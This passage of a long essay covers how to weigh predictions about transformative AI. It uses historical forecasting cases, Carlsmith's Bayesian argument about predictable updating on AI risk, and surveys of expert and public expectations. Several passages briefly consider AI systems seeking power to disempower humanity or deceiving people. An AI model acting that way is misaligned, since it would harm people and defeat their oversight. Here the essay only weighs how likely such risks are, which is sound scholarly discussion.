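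For private thinking, Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. He suggests writing down predictions and checking them, because if things you gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing claims too soon. He also suggests reconsidering when someone you trust asks you to, occasionally fact-checking something you are sure of, and asking how a claim came to your attention. If it occurs to you that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can ignore the thought, because you had no reason to pick that number. Neom deserves more thought, because a government planned to spend $500 billion on it, and a doubter has to explain why. Alexander's explanation is a megalomaniac king whose subjects are afraid to disagree with him. He dislikes this last test because it encourages people to explain why others hold a belief instead of addressing whether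 it is true.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski doesn't think being persuaded is enough reason to believe something. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, he imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You question them for an hour and are completely convinced. This is taking the inside view, which means judging the arguments on their merits. If you take the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the creepy way they speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult. Cegłowski thinks the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, draws in clever people in much the same way, by offering them a god, an apocalypse, a reason for urgency and a cause that needs their money.

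He has reason to be wary of his own judgement. When he lived in Vermont, he used to drive home at night listening to a radio show about fringe theories, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He borrows the term "epistemic learned helplessness" from Alexander, who as a young man read one crank history after another and believed each until he read the rebuttal. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander decided that his feeling of being convinced meant nothing in that field. (Alexander does take the risks of AI seriously.)

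Matthew Graves answered Cegłowski in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Graves agrees that weirdness is evidence, but thinks it should count for little once you have heard the arguments. For example, many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost money.

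This reply works only for people who can tell good arguments from bad ones, which is the ability Cegłowski doubts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Carla is convinced by 90% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones. Being convinced multiplies her odds by 18, so her credence in a claim rises from 1% to about 15%. Dan is also convinced by 90% of sound arguments, but by 60% of unsound ones. Being convinced multiplies his odds by only 1.5, so his credence rises from 1% to about 1.5%. Carla should therefore judge the claim by the argument, while Dan should rely on outward signs such as the robes. People can find out which of the two they resemble by tracking how often they are right, as Alexander suggests, on questions that are settled within a year or so.

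### Moonshine and other cases

In 1913, a prosecutor charged the radio pioneer Lee de Forest with fraud for selling shares in his company. De Forest had said that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before long, which the prosecutor, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, called "absurd and deliberately misleading." Radio did so in 1915. The share offering could still have been dishonest, but the prosecutor had good evidence that the prediction wasn't absurd, because radio had carried Morse code across the ocean more than a decade before the trial.

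People often tell the story of Ernest Rutherford and atomic energy to make doubters feel foolish, but the details make it less useful for that purpose. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium atoms with a beam of protons. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts that the newspaper Reynolds's announced the discovery might multiply the electrical power available to mankind by 160. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that the process was a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

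He was right about the proton beam. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. More than ninety years later, no power station uses a proton beam this way, so anyone who had laughed at the figure of 160 in 1932 would have been right.

His evidence did not justify the word "anyone". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech the next morning, and his annoyance led him to think of the nuclear chain reaction that day. An atom's nucleus repels a proton but not a neutron, which has no electric charge. If a reaction set off by one neutron released more than one new neutron, the process would keep itself going with little energy put in. Szilard filed a patent in June 1934. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported the splitting of uranium in January 1939, and the first reactor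 ran in December 1942.

The clue was available at the Leicester meeting. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report signed A. F. in *Nature*, contains both the warning about "moonshine" and a prediction that the neutron would be "a very powerful weapon of research". But the clue was less obvious then than it looks now. In 1933, nobody knew of an element that would release enough neutrons, and Szilard could not raise the $8,000 he needed to test all 92.

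Rutherford may not have believed what he said. Backreaction describes a paper by the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. If so, his ridicule didn't reflect what he expected. Rutherford had also faced disbelief himself. According to the *Nature* report, in 1907 the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin refused to accept Rutherford's evidence that radium atoms change into other elements. When a colleague suggested in *The Times* that Kelvin would change his mind if he read the evidence, Kelvin answered that he had read Rutherford's book and was still unconvinced.

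Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, the physicists who built the bomb had to consider whether it might set fire to the atmosphere, which sounded more absurd than any of this. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Cegłowski, who tells the story, calls the worry legitimate and says they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for intelligence, so neither believers nor doubters can settle the question of AI by calculation.

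### Forecasting a machine that nobody can build

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi thinks we can dismiss superhuman AI without a calculation. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes her argument from a video by the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, where both are researchers. She says predictions that AI will be smarter than us by 2030 depend on recursive self-improvement, the loop Good described in which machines build better machines. But she argues that nobody can say what operations a machine would need to perform to build one smarter than us, because anyone who knew would already have built it. She concludes that the prediction is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

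The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this argument would apply equally to every future technology, because its only premise about superhuman AI is that such AI doesn't exist yet. It would fully justify Rutherford's dismissal. It would also count against the letter that Szilard wrote and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and against economists' growth forecasts, which rely on inventions that nobody has made yet. Häggström likes a passage by the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb about a Stone Age thinker who cannot predict the wheel without half inventing it. But Taleb uses this difficulty to recommend humility about forecasts, rather than to dismiss a danger as Hattiangadi does.

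Häggström's example of growth forecasts is a stronger challenge to Hattiangadi's argument than his example of the letter. By August 1939, physicists had known about the splitting of uranium for seven months and could describe how a bomb might work, so Hattiangadi could accept the letter and keep her argument. But economists forecast growth from its past record without knowing what will be invented, which shows that one can forecast a result without having the design. She might answer that those forecasts continue a steady trend, while superhuman AI would break one.

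She claims that anyone who knew how would already have built it, but a builder may know what to try and lack the time or money, as Szilard did. A larger problem is her assumption that a machine can do only what its makers know how to do. Engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its operations, and they often can't describe the operations that training produces. According to IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, pointed to an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem to which brilliant mathematicians had devoted their lives, as the "beginning of a significant change". The people who build such a system do not need to know the steps of the proof themselves, although producing a proof is not the same as building a smarter machine.

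Calling a risk speculative also doesn't show that it is no cause for concern. A safety researcher who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence made this point in a comment on an essay by Cal Newport. Nobody can prove that a heater beside the curtains will start a fire, but people move it anyway.

Hattiangadi has a stronger case about the date. A self-improving loop could be possible and still run slowly, so a person who says "by 2030" needs separate evidence about speed. A bad argument against superhuman AI is also not evidence that it is coming. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky makes the converse point that even if such an explosion is impossible, we should still reject invalid arguments for that conclusion.

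Newport, a computer scientist and author, makes a related case that is easier to defend. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why the speaker thinks anyone is about to clone one. Newport thinks people who warn about superintelligence skip the equivalent question, and that when pressed they appeal to self-improvement, a "sleight-of-hand" that spares them from explaining how to build a superintelligence. The safety researcher replied that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and some of the field's founders thought it might kill everyone, it would be entirely reasonable to discuss fences.

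Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and that, if they are possible at all, we are many key innovations away. Unlike Hattiangadi, he accepts that engineers can make reasonable predictions from evidence, so his view allows some forecasts of new technology. But his first claim weakens his second, because someone with no idea how to build a machine also has little idea how many innovations are missing.

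His evidence has also changed. In the Tyrannosaurus essay, he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. By September 2026, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he described AI agents that millions of developers use every day to write and debug code. He still doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are so uneven. That claim is about the machines, so testing them can support or refute it.

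### A short test

Someone who finds a prediction absurd can start by asking what mechanism the prediction relies on and what would have to be false for it to come true.

| Prediction | Mechanism | What would have to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Proton beams will multiply the world's electricity (1932) | Protons split atoms, which release energy | Measurements showing that the beam uses more energy than it releases |
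| Radio will carry the voice across the Atlantic (1913) | Better transmitters and receivers | Nothing that physicists had established |
| Neutrons will release atomic energy (1934) | A chain reaction | Nothing established, though nobody knew a suitable element |
| A UFO will land in two years | None that anyone can check | A great deal of ordinary experience |
| AI will improve itself until it far surpasses us | AI does the research that produces better AI | The view that improvements become harder to find faster than better AI can find them |

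No law of physics rules out the last row, but it has a serious critic. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported. Someone who doubts the idea for this reason knows what evidence would change their mind.

The doubter should state the rule behind the doubt and test it on past cases. "Nobody knows how to build it" would have ruled out Szilard's patent in 1934, and "the people who believe it are strange" would have ruled out many inventors. "The beam uses more energy than it releases" would have ruled out the claim in Reynolds's but not the idea of using neutrons. Believers can test their own rules the same way. One favourite is that people laughed at the Wright brothers too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied with the astronomer Carl Sagan's line that they also laughed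 at Bozo the Clown, so being laughed at doesn't show that a claim is right.

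## Checking gut belief against stated belief

Someone may accept the case for transformative AI and still plan their life as if nothing will change. What they say when asked to reason it out (their stated belief) then differs from what they feel will happen (their gut belief). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied the dangers of AI for Open Philanthropy, noticed this gap in himself. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he uses probability theory to work out when such a gap is a mistake. He writes about the risk that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, but the reasoning applies to any credence, including one in a transformed world.

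### Surprised by what you predicted

Carlsmith first heard about the risk from AI in 2013 and laughed. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously and worked for a time at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, but he couldn't picture what he was supposed to fear. Late one night he asked a colleague how to imagine an AI killing everyone, and the colleague said "whirling knives". Many people he met at the institute also believed the argument but still expected normal life to go on.

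At the time he took this as a sign that the argument might be wrong, since a gut feeling sometimes reflects things a person's reasoning has missed. He still thinks people should stop and wonder when they don't feel what they say they believe. But he trusts the feeling less than he did, because he has been shocked by things he had predicted. For example, he expected language models to improve fast, but still felt alarmed when he tried the new ones.

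Carlsmith's clearest example is an April 2023 paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. The picture of the town made him feel he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. If he was already nearly certain that he would see something like this, seeing it should hardly have changed his mind.

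He compares it to young men signing up for a war. They would agree, if asked, that the trenches will be horrible and that some of their friends will die, but they leave home among flags and smiling relatives and don't yet expect it the way they later will. Similarly, people know they are going to die, but they still learn something when a doctor estimates how many months they have left. Their earlier lack of feeling was not evidence that the war would be pleasant or that the patient would live forever.

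### Today's credence and tomorrow's

Suppose a person has some credence in a claim H and is about to find out whether an event E has happened. If it has, their new credence should be the conditional probability of H given E, written P(H|E). If it hasn't, their new credence should be P(H|not E). Since H must be true either along with E or without it,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have tomorrow, each weighted by its probability. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that this rule is also known as the law of total expectation. Someone who says 10% today but expects to say 30% on average next week already has a reason to say 30%.

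People can often predict which way their own credence will probably move, even when the average change they expect is zero, though some assume otherwise. Carlsmith gives the example of someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. There is a 99% chance that their credence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, which averages to zero.

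People usually expect their beliefs to move towards what they already think is true. A sceptic about AI, for example, should generally expect to grow more sceptical as comforting evidence arrives. There are exceptions, including one that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. In this example, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is a waterfall, you have a 10% chance of dying, so your overall chance of dying is 8%. You should be 80% confident that you will see no sign and raise that figure to 10%, even though you think you will probably live.

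Someone who thinks that human-level AI is likely, and that it carries a small risk nobody can rule out beforehand, is in a similar position. They can reasonably expect to become more worried for a while, but only enough to go from 8% to 10%. If they are at 50% after passing the place where the sign should have been, the missing sign can't explain the increase.

The rule also limits the chance you can give to a large rise in your credence. If your credence today is p, and q is the chance that it will one day be at least x times as large, then your average future credence is at least q × x × p, even if it drops to zero in every other case. That average has to equal p, so q can be at most 1/x. Under the rule, you can give your credence at most a 50% chance of doubling and at most a 10% chance of growing tenfold.

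### The "scary smart" model

Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was still hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", whatever that means to you. If it is, you will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate of the risk today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But the model doesn't exist yet, and it doesn't frighten you. You guess that a scary smart model would raise the risk to 20%, because that sounds like a sensible increase from 10%.

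| GPT-6 turns out to be | Chance | Risk as you will judge it then | Risk as you guess it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scary smart | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Not scary smart | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall | | 42% | 18% |

So you say 18%, then jump to 50% when the model arrives. You should have given a 2.8-fold increase at most a 36% chance, yet you were 80% sure the model would arrive.

Carlsmith shows how this could cost you money, if bets on the end of the world could pay out. Someone asks you to agree now that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, you will sell them a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. You currently put the risk at 20%, which makes the ticket worth $20, so you accept. When GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, you raise your estimate to 50%. You now think the ticket is worth $50, but you have to sell it for $30.

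The mistake is in the 20%, which is a wrong prediction about yourself. You could not have found it by checking your calculation, because 18% does follow from your figures.

### Five per cent and sixty-five per cent

Carlsmith found the same mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 5% chance that AI seeking power for itself would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. This was the product of the probabilities he gave to six steps, the first being a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would be developed by then. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, so he was implying that if he lived to see such systems, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. When he imagined facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk implied.

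The clash is a little milder than he makes it sound. The 65% was his probability that such systems would be possible and affordable, and he gave a separate 80% probability that there would be strong incentives to build them. If both are true, his estimates imply a risk of about 10%. He evidently expected to be more worried than that too, since he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% within a year, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the report.

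By his own rule, he should have thought it less than 50% likely that his estimate would double. He considers whether the evidence that arrived between the two estimates was strong enough to justify the change, and concludes that he may simply have been wrong in 2021. In that case, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and move to the better number, rather than make a second mistake by keeping a bad estimate to look consistent.

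### Very low and very high numbers

The 1/x limit hardly matters to someone whose credence is 40%, but it is severe for someone whose credence is tiny. Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the idea of self-improving AI, reviewed Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers for rough subjective probabilities, and Thorstad's was 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that credence must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%, which is ten thousand times higher. They must also put the chance of ever reaching 1% at no more than one in 50,000.

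Thorstad's estimates for the separate steps help show what could change his overall estimate. He gave a 75% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070, which is higher than Carlsmith's, and a 20% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. If both came true, his overall estimate should rise less than sevenfold, to about one in 700,000. So he could consistently remain almost entirely unworried even if AI advanced exactly as its builders hope. Nearly all of his scepticism came from two other steps. He gave only a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and a 0.5% chance that the resulting trouble would grow until humanity had lost all control.

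His later work fits those answers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown that AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity for it. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it answered that it wouldn't. A model's answer is weak evidence of what a more powerful model would do. Still, Thorstad has seen several years of rapid progress and has not become more worried, just as someone with his number should have predicted.

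People fail the test when they state a very low probability but half expect to raise it later. Carlsmith imagines a doubter whose credence stays below one in a thousand until the argument appears in a journal like *Nature*. If the doubter thinks there is more than a 10% chance of such a paper within ten years, and would go above 1% on reading it, their credence should already be more than one in a thousand.

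People who are nearly certain of catastrophe face the same limit in reverse. Someone at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance, and to fall to 99% they would have to raise that chance a hundredfold. They must therefore be at least 99% sure that they will never become that hopeful. The limit is much looser for less extreme pessimists. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI called the 5% estimate much too low and put the risk above 77%. He could consistently think there is up to a 46% chance that he will one day consider survival as likely as not.

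Pessimists can also break the rule by refusing to count good news as evidence. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard one say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. If catching an AI system in a deception would raise your credence in catastrophe, then looking hard for deception and finding none has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described witch trials that broke the same rule. If the accused was afraid in prison, her fear was taken as proof of guilt, but so was calm, because witches were believed to pretend to be brave.

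### When the later feeling is the wrong one

All of this assumes that your later credence will be more accurate. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a man with a phobia of flying, who knows that once he boards the plane he will think a crash much more likely. He shouldn't raise his estimate today, because his fear won't be evidence about the plane. Carlsmith admits that it takes judgement to decide whether AI is a similar case. He tends to trust his future self, who will have seen a lot more of the technology, and he thinks he must do so even when that means worrying less. If he expects to feel relieved when he sees an advanced system, he should be less worried now.

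Familiarity can also make people too calm. An AI system that writes working programs or wins a mathematics olympiad may be what someone used to find alarming, but when it arrives their daily life is much the same, and the system seems ordinary. They can't judge from their feelings whether they were too frightened before or have merely got used to it, because that depends on what the system can do.

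*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an essay on the blog The Violet Hour, argues that Carlsmith has misdescribed the error. It traces the bad probabilities to a failure of imagination, in which people agree with an abstract argument without picturing what would happen if it were true. This seems right about the GPT-6 example, where the person who guessed 20% had not pictured the model at all. It also suggests that imagining the situation in some detail before giving a probability would help.

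A large jump between two very small probabilities may mean very little. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40, raising their credence by a factor of ten billion without learning anything. Nobody has precise beliefs about probabilities that small. This is a reason not to rely heavily on Thorstad's figure. He has since called it "too generous", and he also doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, supports that doubt on the grounds that there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the risk. The rule can show that two of a person's numbers conflict, but it can't supply that record, and consistent numbers may still be badly wrong.

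In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the economist Basil Halperin raised a different objection, that predictable changes of mind are not always irrational, because it can take a very long time to learn about something that moves slowly. He cited work on interest rates in *Learning About the Long Run*, by Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021). Professional forecasters of American interest rates make errors that persist in one direction for years, which economists have often taken as a sign of irrationality. Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who followed Bayes' rule perfectly, starting in 1951 with the reasonable belief that rates would stay fairly stable and then learning from the real data. They made the same kinds of errors as the professionals. In further simulations, where the truth was known, the simulated forecasters were still far from it after 70 years. If their starting beliefs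 were centred on the truth, the pattern of errors disappeared.

The rule still holds, because it concerns how people expect their own forecasts to change. An economist looking back can see that the forecasts drifted, but the simulated forecasters never expected them to. So someone who has considered transformative AI more likely every year since 2020 may have reasoned well from a poor starting point. They have something to correct only if they expect the rises to continue. Even then, the correction may be hard to get right. Farmer and colleagues cite research in which adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its new forecasts worse.

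Some people's credences swing back and forth instead of drifting. Carlsmith has days when he can't see how AI could go well, and others when he can barely remember why he was worried. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test for such swings. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p). For a consistent reasoner, total movement equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty. A person at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, and each ten-point swing adds 0.01 to the movement. They should therefore expect no more than nine such swings before the question is settled, and someone who has one every week will exceed that in just over two months. A single record can exceed the average by luck. But large weekly swings more probably mean that the person is remembering different parts of the evidence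 on different days, as Grace suggested to Carlsmith, and their average credence over a month may be a better guide than today's figure.

### What it can cost to feel it

Gut belief sometimes catches up with stated belief, and this can be very unpleasant. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student whom Carlsmith addresses as Nathan describes coming to feel both that he would die one day and that his beliefs about AI were true. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work or help others, deferred his exams, ran his university's effective altruism group badly, and thought less clearly in general. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thought his opinions on the subject had improved somewhat, but he didn't think these benefits outweighed the harm.

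He warned against generalising from his experience. He had a history of obsessive rumination and was having other troubles at the time, and he had always been good at acting on beliefs that he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. His realisation about death came in the same period, so it is impossible to say how much of the harm came from thinking about AI. Another commenter knew of several people whose mental health had suffered after they took in pessimistic beliefs about AI, but nobody in the discussion had figures on how common this is. Carlsmith replied that how to handle such feelings and what they show about the world are separate questions, and that both need attention.

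Nathan advised that some people keep their beliefs and not try to feel them. Carlsmith's rule allows this, because people can make the comparison it requires on paper.

### A two-year check

You can start by choosing a claim with a date and writing down your credence in it. Then you list a few ways the evidence might look in two years, which together should cover every possibility without overlapping. You spend a few minutes imagining each one before writing down the credence you would then have in the claim. Beside that credence, you write the chance that you will see that evidence, then multiply the two figures in each row and add up the results.

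Suppose that Priya, whose numbers are invented, gives a 5% chance that AI will transform the world by 2040.

| What Priya might see by December 2028 | Chance | Her credence then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents run most experiments at a leading laboratory unsupervised | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Agents keep improving but need close supervision | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Progress has clearly stalled | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
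| Total | 100% | | 15.5% |

Her answers imply a credence of 15.5%, about three times the 5% she stated. She has to decide which figure to change. Perhaps the 40% is like the fear of the man on the plane, and a calmer look at the laboratory would justify only 15%. That would lower the total to about 9%, still well above 5%. She might also decide that 25% was too high for the first row, or that her real credence is closer to 15% and she had never worked it out.

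She should keep the table and look at it again in December 2028. If the second row has come true and her estimate is 30% instead of 10%, she should be able to name some other evidence that moved her. If she can't, either the 10% was a guess made too far in advance or the 30% reflects her mood.

A believer who is 90% confident can fill in the same table, and should be especially careful with the last row. If the first row would raise their confidence to 95%, at least one other row must lower it below 90%.

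## Weighing what other people believe

Most people judge how likely AI is to transform the world partly by what their colleagues, experts and journalists take seriously. That is sensible, because other people know things they don't, but some opinions are much better evidence than others.

Bayes' rule applies to other people's opinions as it does to arguments. If a company's engineers would predict a breakthrough almost as often when none was coming as when one was, their prediction should make you only a little more confident that one is coming. Agreement is also weaker evidence when people didn't form their opinions separately, so ten neighbours who all read the same article add little to the evidence in the article itself.

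### The expectations gap

The best evidence on how far insiders and the public disagree comes from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), for which Anthropic asked American adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the samples. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online between 11 and 23 August 2026 and weighted the answers to match the population. 1,334 staff from all departments answered an internal poll. Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered about 2030.

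One set of questions covered when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups nearly agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about what it will be able to do in the future.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
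| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the fourth only adults who use AI at work.

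The public's 39% excludes adults who chose "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of those asked, depending on the question. If they are counted, somewhere between 31% and 34% of adults said yes. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the figure for a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question.

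Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates in the last row; nobody in either group predicted them. They entered each person's answers about AI's abilities, its adoption, its autonomy, the time it saves and how soon displaced workers find new jobs into an economic model that Anthropic had built. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in about four and a half years, close to the pace that forecasters often call transformative. At 5.4%, it would double in about 13 years. The American economy grew by 2.2% last year, so even the public's answers imply a break with the past. Many of these people would probably be surprised by that. Either they expect more change than they realise, or the model turns modest answers into high growth.

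Beliefs about how much time AI saves account for the largest part of the difference in growth. Suppose AI helps with half of all working hours. If it cuts the time for those tasks by a quarter, people produce 14% more per hour overall. If it cuts the time by three-quarters, they produce 60% more. So two people who agree about how widely AI will spread can still expect very different economies.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, most Anthropic staff predicted unemployment above 12% in 2030, while most American workers predicted about 8% or less. Both groups seem to think about the job market in similar ways. In each, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was almost equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do.

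### Why the staff expect more

Anthropic's staff do have unusual experience with AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. That ratio overstates the agents' work, because they spend 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply, according to a summary in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026). Staff also have larger budgets for using AI than most workers and often try models before release. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the employment study, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

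Experience may not explain everything, though, because the staff don't rate today's AI much more highly than the public does. It better explains the answers about time saved. Seeing next year's model early could reasonably change someone's view of next year, but it is less clear that it would tell them much about 2030.

Part of the gap comes from differences between respondents' jobs. IT之家 notes that people in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their work, while people in technology, business and finance expected more. A plumber and a programmer could agree about the future of AI and still give very different answers about their own jobs. But job differences can't explain the gap over a Nobel-level discovery, because that question has nothing to do with the respondent's job.

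Selection could explain why many Anthropic staff hold these beliefs. People who think AI will soon change everything are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and people who think it is overrated are more likely to work elsewhere or leave. If so, many of the staff held these beliefs before they saw anything inside the company, and the survey's 1,334 answers are worth far fewer than 1,334 independent judgements. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether people changed their minds after joining.

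Staff may also have a financial interest in believing that their product will be powerful, since many AI companies pay employees partly in shares. Predicting 12% unemployment is poor advertising, which counts against the idea that they were simply promoting the company. But money can influence what people believe as well as what they say, and a technology would have to be very powerful to cause mass unemployment.

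Better evidence would come from asking new staff the same questions in their first week and again a year later, or from surveying programmers at a bank who use AI all day and own no shares in AI companies. If the bank's programmers also expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, experience with AI would look like the main explanation.

### Experts, superforecasters and the wider public

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a government-run forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In June 2026, the institute published its latest timelines, based on a survey from April and May,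 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The survey's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much as the professionals do. The median expert forecast AGI by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047.

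Both dates assume that such a system arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. That makes the chance of AGI by 2050 about 40% (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%. Experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on the same assumption, which comes to about 20% overall. Without the assumption, the experts' median date would fall in the later 2050s. These estimates are rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

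The Anthropic staff's 91% and the experts' 2050 are answers to different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. An AI system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be worse than the best lawyers, editors and wedding planners at their jobs.

In a question closer to transformative AI, the panel estimated how likely AI was to reach each level of Silver's technological Richter scale by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, the level of electricity, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Transformative AI means level 9 or higher, so they gave it about a 35% chance in total. The superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records in this survey, gave it about 32%, so they consider a transformed world by 2040 less likely than not, but far from absurd.

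Their expectations are also rising. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. AI nearly reached one forecast before the survey closed. The median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and on 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

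The panel's definition of AGI also depends on opinion, because AGI is considered to have arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it has. Forecasters must therefore predict what other forecasters will say. The institute had to revise an earlier report after critics objected to a similar feature of one of its questions, as described in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

The public-opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on the same panel. Across 68 forecasts, experts consistently predicted faster progress than the public. On questions about AI's abilities, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. In one exception, the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by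 2030. AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

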